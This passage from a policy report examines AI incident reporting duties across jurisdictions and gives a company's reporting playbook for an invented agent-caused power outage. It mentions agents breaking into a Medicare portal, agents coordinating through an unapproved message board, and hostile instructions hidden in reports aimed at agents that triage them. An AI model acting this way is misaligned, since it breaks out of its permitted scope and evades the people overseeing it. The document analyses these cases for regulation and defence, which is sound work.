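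The definition of a widespread infringement has a similar weakness. One of its two forms requires the same operator to commit the breach in at least three member states at the same time, so it does not cover three companies in three countries whose similar agents make the same unlawful decision. The other form might still apply, but only if one company's act harms people in at least two other countries.

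Regnier and Virkkunen don't address these objections in the remarks that ABC Color and Bot Mutiny quote. The Commission could change its causation test when it finalises the guidance, for example by counting every system in a group that jointly caused the harm. Mandatory reporting of near misses would require an amendment to the Act, because Article 3 defines a serious incident.

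## Incident reporting duties in the United States, Australia and elsewhere

If the invented outage had happened in California, no AI law there would have required anyone to report it. The US states that have passed AI incident laws wrote them for companies that train the largest models, and Australia plans to do the same. For a company that only uses an agent, any duty to report comes from older rules on cybersecurity, electricity or vehicles, few of which mention AI.

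### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The law's reporting duty has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

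The Act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

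A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Monday outage injured nobody and cost 1.9 million euros, several hundred times less than the damage threshold, so it does not qualify even if the agent runs on a frontier model.

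Under California's AI safety law, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The 24-hour report goes to an authority suited to the incident, such as the police. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the public can also use the reporting channel, so a water company whose pumps had stopped could file its own report.

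Under the code section that Counsel Stack reproduces, a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. That isn't enough to find a cause, and Pustozerova and colleagues' 17 elements would help an investigator far more. But a developer can fill in four items in an hour, so the form doesn't justify a late report. The item on internal use is also well chosen, because the agents in the best-known incidents of 2026 were in training or under test.

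Law firms disagree about who has to report incidents under California's frontier AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) applies the duty to large frontier developers, while ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* extends it to all frontier developers. ZwillGen's reading matches the statute, whose reporting clause applies to "a frontier developer" of any size. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, from which the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A start-up with little revenue but enough investment to train a very large model would have to report, but the Act sets no fine if it doesn't.

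California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the Attorney General and the emergency office may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. A business that uses the same model would therefore learn little about what went wrong. If a developer's model damages someone else's system, the Act doesn't require the developer to tell the owner.

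### Testing the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents

The published accounts of the OpenAI agent's break-in at the Medicare statistics portal don't describe a reportable incident, though many people would expect an AI incident law to cover the break-ins of summer 2026. The agent injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage. That leaves only the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, and the accounts don't describe any.

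The Hugging Face attack comes closer, since the agents used an improvised message board that OpenAI had not approved. The state could argue that this was a way around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could answer that the agents were not hiding anything from it, that they were taking a cybersecurity test, and that the attack did not demonstrate a higher risk of mass casualties. The exception for tests designed to bring out deception might not help OpenAI, because this was not such a test. The state would still have to prove the other parts of the definition.

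If both incidents had qualified, the deadlines would have been useful only for the Medicare breach. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, when the companies had already been working together for two weeks. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so that report would have been due by 27 August, 14 days before OpenAI's email to Services Australia. California's emergency office would then have had to decide for itself whether to tell anyone in Australia.

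### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment aligned some key definitions with California's but kept a much shorter deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

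| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The state, under rules from a new office in its Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Does it reach a company that only uses an agent? | No | No | No |

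Some Illinois incidents must be reported within 24 hours, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Summaries of the Illinois law, like those of California's, differ on which developers must report. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) mentions only large developers, but the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* puts the reporting duty on frontier developers and gives large ones further duties, including an annual audit by an independent third party. The audit might reveal incidents that a developer had failed to report.

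A 72-hour limit can allow a later report than a 15-day limit if the two start from different events. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes New York's December text, which counted the 72 hours from when the developer determined that a critical safety incident had occurred. Suppose a developer finds strong evidence of an incident on 5 March but doesn't formally decide that it qualifies until 10 April. If the evidence counts as discovery, California's 15-day limit makes the report due on 20 March. Under the December wording, the New York report is due on 13 April. A developer can also dispute when it "discovered" an incident under California's rule, but discovery is harder to postpone than a formal decision.

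Berman and Oberfield also describe a concession that lets a developer that reports an event limit its liability by stating which parts were within its control and which were up to third parties. The maker of the invented agent's underlying model would probably use this to point to the software company's scaffolding and the electricity company's maintenance note. A regulator should treat such a statement as one party's account, much like an attribution event whose author has an interest in the result.

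New York reduced the penalties in its RAISE Act before the bill became law. The original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million after that, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* gives limits of $1 million and $3 million for the version the governor signed in December. For a company with annual revenue over $500 million, a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of revenue. Bad publicity from a hidden incident would probably cost such a company more.

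### Federal law

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to report AI incidents. IAPP describes a December 2025 White House executive order that instead aims to limit the states through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the three Acts stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. In case Congress acts, California's SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict.

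The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 doesn't change this, since it is voluntary. The terms the press has described are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and none of these is a duty to report incidents to the government.

An ordinary company that runs an agent may still have to report under other federal rules.

| Federal rule | Who reports | Example of a reportable event | Time limit |
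|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, Form OE-417 | Electric utilities | More than 50,000 customers lose power for at least an hour | 6 hours |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Form 8-K | Companies listed on US markets | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | 4 business days after the company determines that it is material |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Critical infrastructure companies, once the final rule takes effect | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes it occurred |

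The Monday outage affected 14,000 customers, so it falls below the energy department's threshold. If an intruder had planted the false maintenance note, the same form would require a report within one hour, because a cyberattack that interrupts the electricity system must be reported however few customers it affects. An American distributor that assumed somebody had mistyped the note could therefore miss that deadline.

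The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident is broader. When it adopted the rule in 2023, the SEC explained that an accident can count even without malicious activity. If an agent emailed a customer database to the wrong address, that might qualify. The company would have to judge whether investors would care, and 1.9 million euros is too little to matter to most listed companies.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

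Federal regulators in the United States already collect crash reports on one kind of autonomous system. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which drive the vehicle themselves, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road.

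A company has to report if the system was switched on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash was serious enough. After an amendment that took effect in June 2025, the thresholds work roughly like this:

- Within five days: somebody died or went to hospital, the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deployed.
- Monthly: other crashes of automated driving systems with property damage above $1,000.
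- No report: a Level 2 crash in which the worst result was that a vehicle needed towing.

Before the amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, a towed vehicle was enough to make a Level 2 crash reportable, and there was no $1,000 minimum. The reporting period starts when the company receives notice, which the order defines to include unverified allegations from any source, so a company can't wait until its own investigation confirms a crash.

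NHTSA's 30-second window is the most useful idea for AI agents, because applying it takes only a timestamped log and nobody has to establish that the system caused the crash. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, a company can argue for weeks about whether its system probably caused the harm.

A similar rule for the invented distributor would require a report on any unplanned loss of supply that begins within 30 seconds after one of the agent's switching commands. The Monday outage began one second after the command, so it would qualify at once. The price is that some reports would concern coincidences:

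```
time covered by the windows = 72 commands × 30 seconds = 36 minutes a day
share of the day            = 36 / 1,440               = 2.5 percent
```

If the network has 400 unrelated outages a year, about ten would fall inside a window by chance, and an authority could handle that many extra reports. The test would work badly for an agent that acts on everything every four seconds, because almost every outage would follow some action. It should therefore apply only to actions that can cause the harm in question.

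The scheme also has limits as a source of statistics. The order doesn't require companies to report the miles their vehicles drive, so a company with many crashes may simply have many vehicles. Companies also learn of more crashes when their cars send them data. Changing the reporting threshold changes the count as well. If 100 crashes a month were reportable and 30 of them caused less than $1,000 of damage, the new minimum would cut the count to 70 even if the roads were no safer. An authority that changes the threshold for reporting agent incidents should therefore publish counts under both the old and new thresholds for a while.

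A prompt report can also be misleading. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path. It stopped, then pulled over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company paid a $1.5 million civil penalty in 2024 and a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report. The regulator could prove the omission because video showed what had happened. An authority that receives reports about software agents would need access to the agents' traces to prove a similar omission.

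### Australia: what the government plans

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety duties for companies that develop frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six of them. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
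- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". The announcement included no draft legislation, start date, definition of an incident or deadline in hours to replace "rapidly". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the standards would require a proper way to give notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of press reports.

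The government seems to have added incident reporting to these plans late. It set up an Office of AI on 15 July to design the standards. According to the *Office of AI* page from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the standards cover energy and water rules for data centres and copyright protection for creators. The Medicare breach became public two months after the office was set up.

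The government commissioned a rapid review of that breach and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, also on 10 November. One is to consider mandatory reporting, within fixed times, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Misaligned behaviour means, roughly, that a model pursues something its developer did not intend, so the duty could apply before any harm occurred. Such a rule would clearly have covered the Medicare breach. The review also recommended exploring protections for organisations that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Neither the EU's Article 73 nor California's Act protects organisations that report near misses in general.

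Other recommendations concern criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes a proposed "failure to prevent" offence for a company that did not take reasonable steps to stop its model when the model "engages in harmful conduct". Outsiders can't examine the reasoning behind these recommendations because the government has not released the full review, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons.

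The "reasonable steps" standard would make the records and checks in an organisation's own systems important evidence. A developer could use a complete trace, a tested rule and an alert that reached a person to show what it had done, but would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable steps if it had ignored a warning about an improvised message board. The offence would apply to the company that develops the model, so the invented electricity company would probably not be a defendant, though its logs might be evidence.

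### Australia: protecting companies that report

In October, the Australian Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote to Albanese recommending that companies deploying frontier models and agents in Australia track incidents, report them promptly and meet clear deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays an ABC News report. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the committee's final report, which makes 46 recommendations. The report keeps the call for deadlines and also calls for evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, who might notice incidents the company had missed or played down.

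The committee also wants to extend limited-use protection, which stops regulators from using what a company tells certain authorities to penalise it. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what they find. According to Piper Alderman, the protection in the October letter covered information that companies disclose voluntarily, while the version in the final report covers information they have to disclose. The second version suits a mandatory scheme much better, because protection for voluntary disclosures wouldn't cover the reports that companies are required to make.

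If a developer reports that its agent entered a hospital's booking system, limited use prevents the regulator from fining the developer based on that report. The regulator can still ask the hospital for its access logs, find the same entry and fine the developer on that evidence. It is hard to prove that the regulator would have looked at those logs without the report. If it wouldn't have, limited use gives the developer little protection. But if regulators can't use any evidence found after a report, a developer could avoid a fine by reporting early.

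The criminal proposals make this harder, because a lawyer will hesitate to let a company report an incident if the report might help to prosecute the company for failing to prevent it. The recommendations don't settle whether limited use would extend to criminal cases. I expect first reports to be slow and guarded unless limited use does cover those cases, at least for facts the company discloses in the first few days.

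### Australia: what is already law

The Australian Federal Police told the committee that it had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. The Head Topics compilation describes the breach as having broken no current law. Whether a court would agree is uncertain, because Australia's computer offences depend partly on intent and nobody has tested how they apply to an agent.

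Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires the company responsible for a critical asset to report a cyber security incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects the asset's availability, and within 72 hours if the effect is smaller but still relevant. An electricity distribution network that serves at least 100,000 customers is generally a critical asset. The Act counts unauthorised access, modification or impairment as an incident. If the invented distributor were in Australia and large enough, it would have to decide whether its agent's fourth command was "unauthorised", since Rule 2 forbade the command but the agent sent it from its own account with a valid permission.

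These duties fall on the organisation whose system was affected. When an outside developer's agent gets into a system, the owner can report only what it notices, and Services Australia noticed nothing until OpenAI emailed it. The planned duty on developers would fill that gap for frontier companies. A smaller company that builds an agent on another company's model would not be covered, unless the final definitions are broader than the announcement suggests.

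For now, the Australian government handles AI incidents through its general crisis framework, according to *Keep Australians safe* from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It had aimed to introduce legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, UA.News reports.

### China, India and other countries

Several countries have general cybersecurity rules that can reach an agent, and their definitions give very different results for the same event.

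China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since 1 November 2025, cover incidents that result from human error, attacks, software defects or breakdowns. Operators must report any incident that passes a severity threshold, such as direct losses above 5 million yuan (about 600,000 euros). A loss of 1.9 million euros would pass that threshold whether an intruder planted the false note or a planner mistyped it. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other companies have four. A company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none.

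India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued directions in April 2022 that require companies to report certain kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them. These include attacks and malicious or suspicious activity that affect systems related to artificial intelligence. An Indian distributor whose staff recognised a planted note as suspicious at 02:11 would have to report it by 08:11, but probably would not have to report a typing mistake.

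| Country | Main text | Does it reach an ordinary company whose agent makes a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Cybersecurity incident reporting measures, 2025 | Yes, above the severity threshold |
| India | CERT-In directions, 2022 | Mostly only after an attack or suspicious activity |
| Singapore | Cybersecurity Act 2018 | Mostly only after unauthorised activity, and only for critical systems; two hours |
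| United Kingdom | Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Only for essential services, after a significant disruption; 72 hours |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | No; makers of the largest models must monitor and respond to safety incidents, but the Act sets no deadline for reporting one |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | No; the government can investigate cases, but the Act has no penalties |

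The British government introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require a first notice within 24 hours and also cover incidents that could have a significant impact. In Singapore, IMDA's framework for agents is voluntary guidance.

A company that operates in several countries could plan around the shortest reporting deadline that might apply to it, such as one hour in China or six hours in India. That isn't a reason to send every report to every authority, because an authority will keep a premature report even if it has no use for it.

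### What a common format would change

The OECD's common reporting framework, by Perset, Aranda and Rispal, sets out what an incident report can contain. Its 29 items, in eight groups, cover basic facts about the incident, the harm, effects on people and the environment, the economic setting, the data, the model, the system's task and output, and anything else relevant. Because most items are optional, a person with little technical knowledge can file a usable report. The framework is voluntary, and governments can adapt it.

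If authorities adopted the same items, they could combine their reports and search them. Suppose the same agent cuts power in three countries after a faulty update. If all three reports listed the agent and its version in the same fields, a search would show three outages involving one version. With separate national forms, the version might be in a free-text description in one report and missing from another, and a third might include only the supplier's name.

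The framework leaves the legal questions to each government. The invented case shows which differences would remain.

| Question | Would a shared format settle it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| When did the outage start? | Yes, if the item includes a time zone | Everyone records the same fact |
| What role did the AI system play? | Partly | The choices are the same, but investigators may choose differently |
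| Is the incident serious enough to report? | No | The EU requires irreversible disruption, California more than $1 billion of damage or other grave harm, and China a loss above 5 million yuan |
| Who reports, and by when? | No | The duty can fall on the provider, the deployer or the maker of the model, with limits from one hour to 15 days |
| Who can read the report? | No | California exempts reports from public records requests, while NHTSA publishes many crash details |

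The second row is the most likely to mislead. One investigator could classify the agent in the Monday outage as the direct cause, because its command cut the power. Another could call it a contributing factor, because a person wrote the false note and no program enforced Rule 2. Both would have filled in the form correctly, so a database's count of direct causes would depend on who filed the reports. Publishing worked examples with the form would reduce this inconsistency, as would adding a field for the evidence behind the classification.

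Duplicate reports are another problem, because even with a shared format, some body would have to issue an incident number to link reports on the same outage. Without that number, an analyst would have to match reports by time and place, which works for an outage at 02:10 in one city but fails for an agent that visits thousands of websites over two months.

A deployer also can't fill in every item on the form. The electricity company, for example, doesn't know how much computing power trained the model behind its agent or what data the developer used. It should enter "unknown" and name the company that could answer. If a form doesn't allow "unknown", people will guess, and the database will mix guesses with facts.

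Without waiting for governments to agree, a company can keep one file with the 29 items for each incident and copy from it whatever each authority requires. California's four-item report would take minutes to produce from such a file. The company would still have to explain separately under each law why the incident qualifies, because an event that is a critical safety incident in one place may be a routine fault in another.

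## Preparing the reports and testing the whole process

After the Monday outage, the electricity company may have to notify two public authorities, its insurer, the software company and several customers, each by a different deadline. Staff shouldn't have to look up these duties while they are trying to restore power. Before an incident, the company needs to list the duties in a table and have its staff practice using it at least once.

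### A table of duties

Each row holds one duty. The owners and dates below are invented.

| Trigger | Recipient | Clock | Form | Owner | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant disruption of supply (NIS2) | National cybersecurity authority | 24 and 72 hours from awareness; final report a month after the 72-hour one | Authority's web form | Company lawyer | 5 October 2026 |
| The same, if the state has named the company a critical entity (CER) | National authority for critical entities | 24 hours; detailed report within a month | Authority's web form | Company lawyer | 5 October 2026 |
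| Event that may lead to an insurance claim | Insurer, at the address in the contract | 72 hours from awareness | Letter and email | Insurance manager | 1 September 2026 |
| Reason to suspect that the agent contributed to harm | Software company's duty contact | 12 hours | Phone call, then email | Engineer on duty | 1 September 2026 |
| Loss of supply to a connected system | Water company's control room, hospitals | At once | Phone script | Control-room supervisor | 5 October 2026 |
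| Personal data breach | Data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness | Online form | Data protection officer | 12 March 2026 |
| Serious incident under the AI Act | Software company, then the market surveillance authority | 24 hours; probably no duty before 2 December 2027 | Email; the Commission's template is a draft | Company lawyer | 5 October 2026 |

The trigger for a report has to be something a tired person can recognise. "Significant disruption" is a legal judgement, so the company should add its own rule of thumb, such as any unplanned loss of power to more than 5,000 customers for an hour. Each deadline needs a starting event as well as a length. Each report's owner, such as the insurance manager, needs a deputy because the owner may be on holiday.

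Staff can fill in part of most forms long before an incident, because some of the information rarely changes suddenly. The European Commission's draft template for AI Act reports has five sections, and according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025), it begins with administrative information and data about the system.

### A template that names the wrong law

Microsoft's incident workflow for agents shows why the last column is needed. As of 1 June 2026, the workflow's notification template listed the "Colorado AI Act (SB 21-169)" and a duty to notify affected consumers within 90 days of discovering a consequential decision that harmed a consumer.

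The Colorado AI Act was SB 24-205, not SB 21-169, which is a 2021 law about insurers (Colorado General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Protecting Consumers from Unfair Discrimination in Insurance Practices*). As summarised in *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), the Act gave a deployer that discovered algorithmic discrimination 90 days to disclose it to the attorney general. It separately gave consumers rights to information about a decision and a chance to appeal. The template seems to have merged the two duties, which leaves out the attorney general.

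The law had also changed by June, because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes. From 1 January 2027, a deployer must give a consumer a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. The summary mentions no 90-day notice. The January date could also move, because x.AI is challenging the law in court, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A company that relied on the template in June would have prepared a notice to the wrong recipient, under the wrong bill number, for a duty that the state had repealed before it took effect.

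The template's European entry has the wrong article number. It also gives 15 days to report any serious incident, but the limit for disruption of critical infrastructure is two days, so a provider that relied on the entry could report such a disruption 13 days late. Both errors match the Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so whoever wrote the entry may have worked from that draft.

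Correct entries also go out of date. Microsoft (2026) announced the toolkit on 2 April, giving August 2026 as the date for the EU's high-risk duties and June 2026 for Colorado's law. Legislators had moved both dates within four months. *State-Level AI Laws*, an online compliance table for financial firms, has the right Colorado bill number but still showed the June date after the repeal. *Control 3.4*, a page on incident reporting from the same site, does include the line "Last Verified: 2026-02-03", so a reader in October can see that it was last checked eight months earlier.

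A date is useful only if the person who entered it checked the law or contract itself, not another company's summary. At fifteen minutes a row, the electricity company could review the table above in under two hours every three months.

### The Monday outage, hour by hour

The timeline below assumes that the outage counts as significant under NIS2.

| Time | What the company knows | Notice |
|---|---|---|
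| Monday 02:11 | 14,000 customers have no power, and the agent had just sent a command | None yet, but every clock may have started |
| 02:20 | The command may be the cause | Calls to the water company and hospitals; a message to affected households |
| 02:45 | The command probably caused the outage | Alert to the lawyer and insurance manager |
| 02:50 | The same | Call and email to the software company (due 14:11) |
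| 05:10 | Power is back | Message to everyone contacted at 02:20 |
| 09:30 | The same | First notice to the insurer (due Thursday 02:11) |
| 11:00 | Nobody knows why the agent sent the command | Early warning under NIS2 and first notification under CER (both due Tuesday 02:11) |
| Wednesday 15:00 | Crews have found no failed component | NIS2 notification (due Thursday 02:11) |
| Thursday 16:00 | A false note and a missing check are the probable cause | Corrections to the insurer, the software company and both authorities |
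| A month after Monday's notification | Most of the investigation's results | CER detailed report |
| A month after Wednesday's notification | The likely root cause | NIS2 final report |

Three of these deadlines fall at about two in the morning, so in practice the early warning is due by Monday evening and the other two by Wednesday evening. Deadlines set in hours don't normally pause for weekends. If the outage had begun at 02:11 on a Saturday, the 72 hours would have ended at 02:11 on Tuesday and included one working day instead of three, and the early warning would have been due on Sunday. The lawyer and the engineer therefore both need weekend deputies.

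The company should also record that it decided not to report under the AI Act because power came back, the equipment survived, and nobody has reported a death or a hospital stay. If a letter about a bad fall arrives in March, whoever opens it can see which of those reasons no longer holds.

Thursday's finding could require more notices. Suppose the investigators conclude at 16:00 that an intruder planted the false note through a weakness in the agent's software and also copied customer records. If the software company hears this at once, it has until 16:00 on Friday to send an early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act and until 16:00 on Sunday to send a full notification. Both reports go through a single online platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The electricity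 company would also have until 16:00 on Sunday to tell the data protection authority about the copied records.

### What to write while the cause is unknown

Because NIS2 and the AI Act both let a company report in stages, its first report can be short. An early warning for the Monday outage might read:

> Report 1, Monday 11:00 (UTC+2). At 02:10 today, 14,000 customers lost electricity for three hours. *Confirmed:* our AI agent opened switch 27 one second before the outage began. *Probable:* that command caused the outage. *Unknown:* why the agent sent it, and whether anyone interfered with the agent. We have suspended its switching permission. We will send the next report by Wednesday 15:00.

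The line about interference matters because NIS2 requires an early warning to indicate whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act. "Unknown" is an honest answer on Monday, but "no evidence of an attack" would be a bad one if nobody had looked. OpenAI's first email about the Medicare portal gave a similar assurance about credentials, which its later statement contradicted. It is safer to state what the company has and hasn't checked: "We have checked who logged in to the maintenance system since Friday and found no unfamiliar account. We have not yet checked the agent's memory."

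A correction should be a new, numbered report that repeats the old sentence, gives the new one and explains what the recipient should now do differently. On Thursday the company would write to the software company that report 1 gave the reason for the command as unknown, but that a false maintenance note now appears to have misled the agent. It would add that the software company should check whether its other customers' agents rely on notes without comparing them with live readings. If somebody may have acted on the old statement, the owner should also phone.

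Drawing every notice from the same incident file also keeps them consistent, which matters because the company has different things to gain from each reader. Its insurance covers software errors, so it might be tempted to emphasize the software to the insurer and play down its own mistyped note in every notice. The insurer, the authority and the software company may well compare the notices, and conflicting accounts of the cause would damage the claim more than the note would.

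### What to leave out

The company's full trace contains far more than any recipient needs. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend varying the detail with the purpose, depending on whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court. For the Monday outage that might mean:

| Recipient | Receives | Doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Water company | Time, lines affected, possible role of the agent, next update | Trace, staff names |
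| Insurer | The above, estimated loss, provisional cause, a list of the records kept | Customers' medical details, credentials |
| Software company | Stored context, tool calls and versions for the 02:10 decision | Other customers' data, insurance terms |
| Cybersecurity authority | Effects, cause, measures taken | Network diagrams, unless it asks and offers a secure channel |
| Public | Time, number of customers, role of the agent, measures taken | Which switch to open to black out 14,000 homes |

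For published reports, Pustozerova and colleagues would replace narrative text with categories broad enough for many reports to share. Choosing the categories is difficult. Suppose an authority receives 500 reports a year and publishes only the country, sector and month of each. With 27 countries, 18 sectors and 12 months, there are 5,832 combinations. If the reports were spread among them at random, about 92 percent would be the only report in their combination, and anyone who remembered a blackout in that country in that month could name the company. Publishing only the year and sector leaves 18 categories with about 28 reports each, which hides the companies but also most of what another distributor would want to learn.

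### Attacks on the reporting channel

An attacker can exploit a company's duty to report incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attack on a critical system whose sole aim is to make the victim disclose confidential information in its incident report. A rival could, for example, cause a small fault in the electricity company's agent, hoping that the published report would reveal how the agent works. The main defence is to separate what the company logs from what it discloses.

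Aggregate figures can also reveal a single company's loss. Suppose the authority publishes the average loss in a category only when the category has at least five reports. The electricity company files one, and a competitor files four false ones under different names, each claiming a loss of 100,000 euros. The authority publishes an average of 460,000 euros, from which the competitor can calculate that the electricity company reported a loss of 1.9 million euros.

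```
total of five reports  = 5 × 460,000           = 2,300,000
electricity company    = 2,300,000 − 4 × 100,000 = 1,900,000
```

The competitor now knows the exact loss. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several. An authority can prevent it by verifying who files each report.

Reports can also contain hidden instructions to AI models. If the false maintenance note contains such instructions and the company pastes the note into its report, an agent that sorts reports for the authority might follow them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could disclose or embed information by exploiting agents that file or analyse reports. An agent that reads incoming reports should therefore have no permission to send anything out, and the company should attach suspicious text as a clearly labelled file instead of including it in the body of the report.

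The easiest attack may be a false notice. Someone could email the control room on Monday afternoon, claim to be the software company and attach a "corrected version" of the agent, or claim to be the authority and ask for the whole trace. Staff should call back on the number in the table of duties, never on a number in the message. Calling back also gives them a reason to keep the table's numbers correct.

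### Planted violations, a replayed night and a round of phone calls

A planted violation is a deliberate breach that the checks should catch. The electricity company could plant a fourth command within the hour, a command on a hospital line with no approval, a command deleted from the agent's log but still in the control system's log, and a false note in the agent's memory. Some planted violations should break no written rule. For example, a permitted command sent to the wrong switch tests the outcome rule, which nobody wrote with that exact command in mind.

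The planted commands have to go to a simulator. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Anthropic models that breached three organisations were all taking tests, so somebody should first confirm that a planted command can't reach a real switch. Software can run hundreds of these tests against the checker without disturbing anyone. Tests that ring the engineer's phone should be rare, perhaps one a month, or staff will start to assume that every alert is a drill.

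To replay an incident, the company runs the stored trace of the Monday night through its current checks and gives staff the results at the pace at which they first arrived. At 02:11 the engineer gets only the alert. The lawyer has to draft the early warning from what the file contained at 11:00. A second run can change one fact, for instance that an intruder wrote the note, to test whether staff recognise that extra notices are now required. Drafts stay inside the company because an authority that received one by mistake would treat it as a real report.

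Testing the contacts takes an afternoon. Someone calls every number in the table, writes to every mailbox, logs in to every reporting website and asks whoever answers what they would do with a notice at 02:20. Services Australia's inbox would have failed this test because staff opened it once a day, even though email arrived. If each of 12 contacts has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 54 percent.

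### Measuring the process

| Measure | From | To | Monday night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The event | An alert reaches a person | 1 minute |
| Time to attribute | The event | First recorded attribution event | 35 minutes |
| Time to notify | The event | The recipient confirms that they understand | 10 minutes for the water company; 7 hours 20 minutes for the insurer |
| Planted violations found | | | None planted |

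These figures assume that the recipients confirmed immediately. The company should measure time to notify until a person confirms receipt, because a sent email doesn't show that anyone has read it. It should record this time separately for each recipient, since an average of the water company's and the insurer's times would not represent either one.

Average detection time can mislead because it leaves out incidents that nobody finds. If staff find nine of ten planted violations within a minute and never find the tenth, the average is still at most one minute. The share of violations found has to appear next to the average detection time.

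The company needs to plant many violations to estimate reliably what share the checks find. If they find 18 of 20, the measured rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. If they find all 20, they could still be missing one in seven. To be 95 percent confident that the checks miss fewer than 1 percent, the company would have to plant about 300 violations and find every one. Even then, the result would hold only for the kinds of violation it had thought to plant.

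### Does reporting reduce harm?

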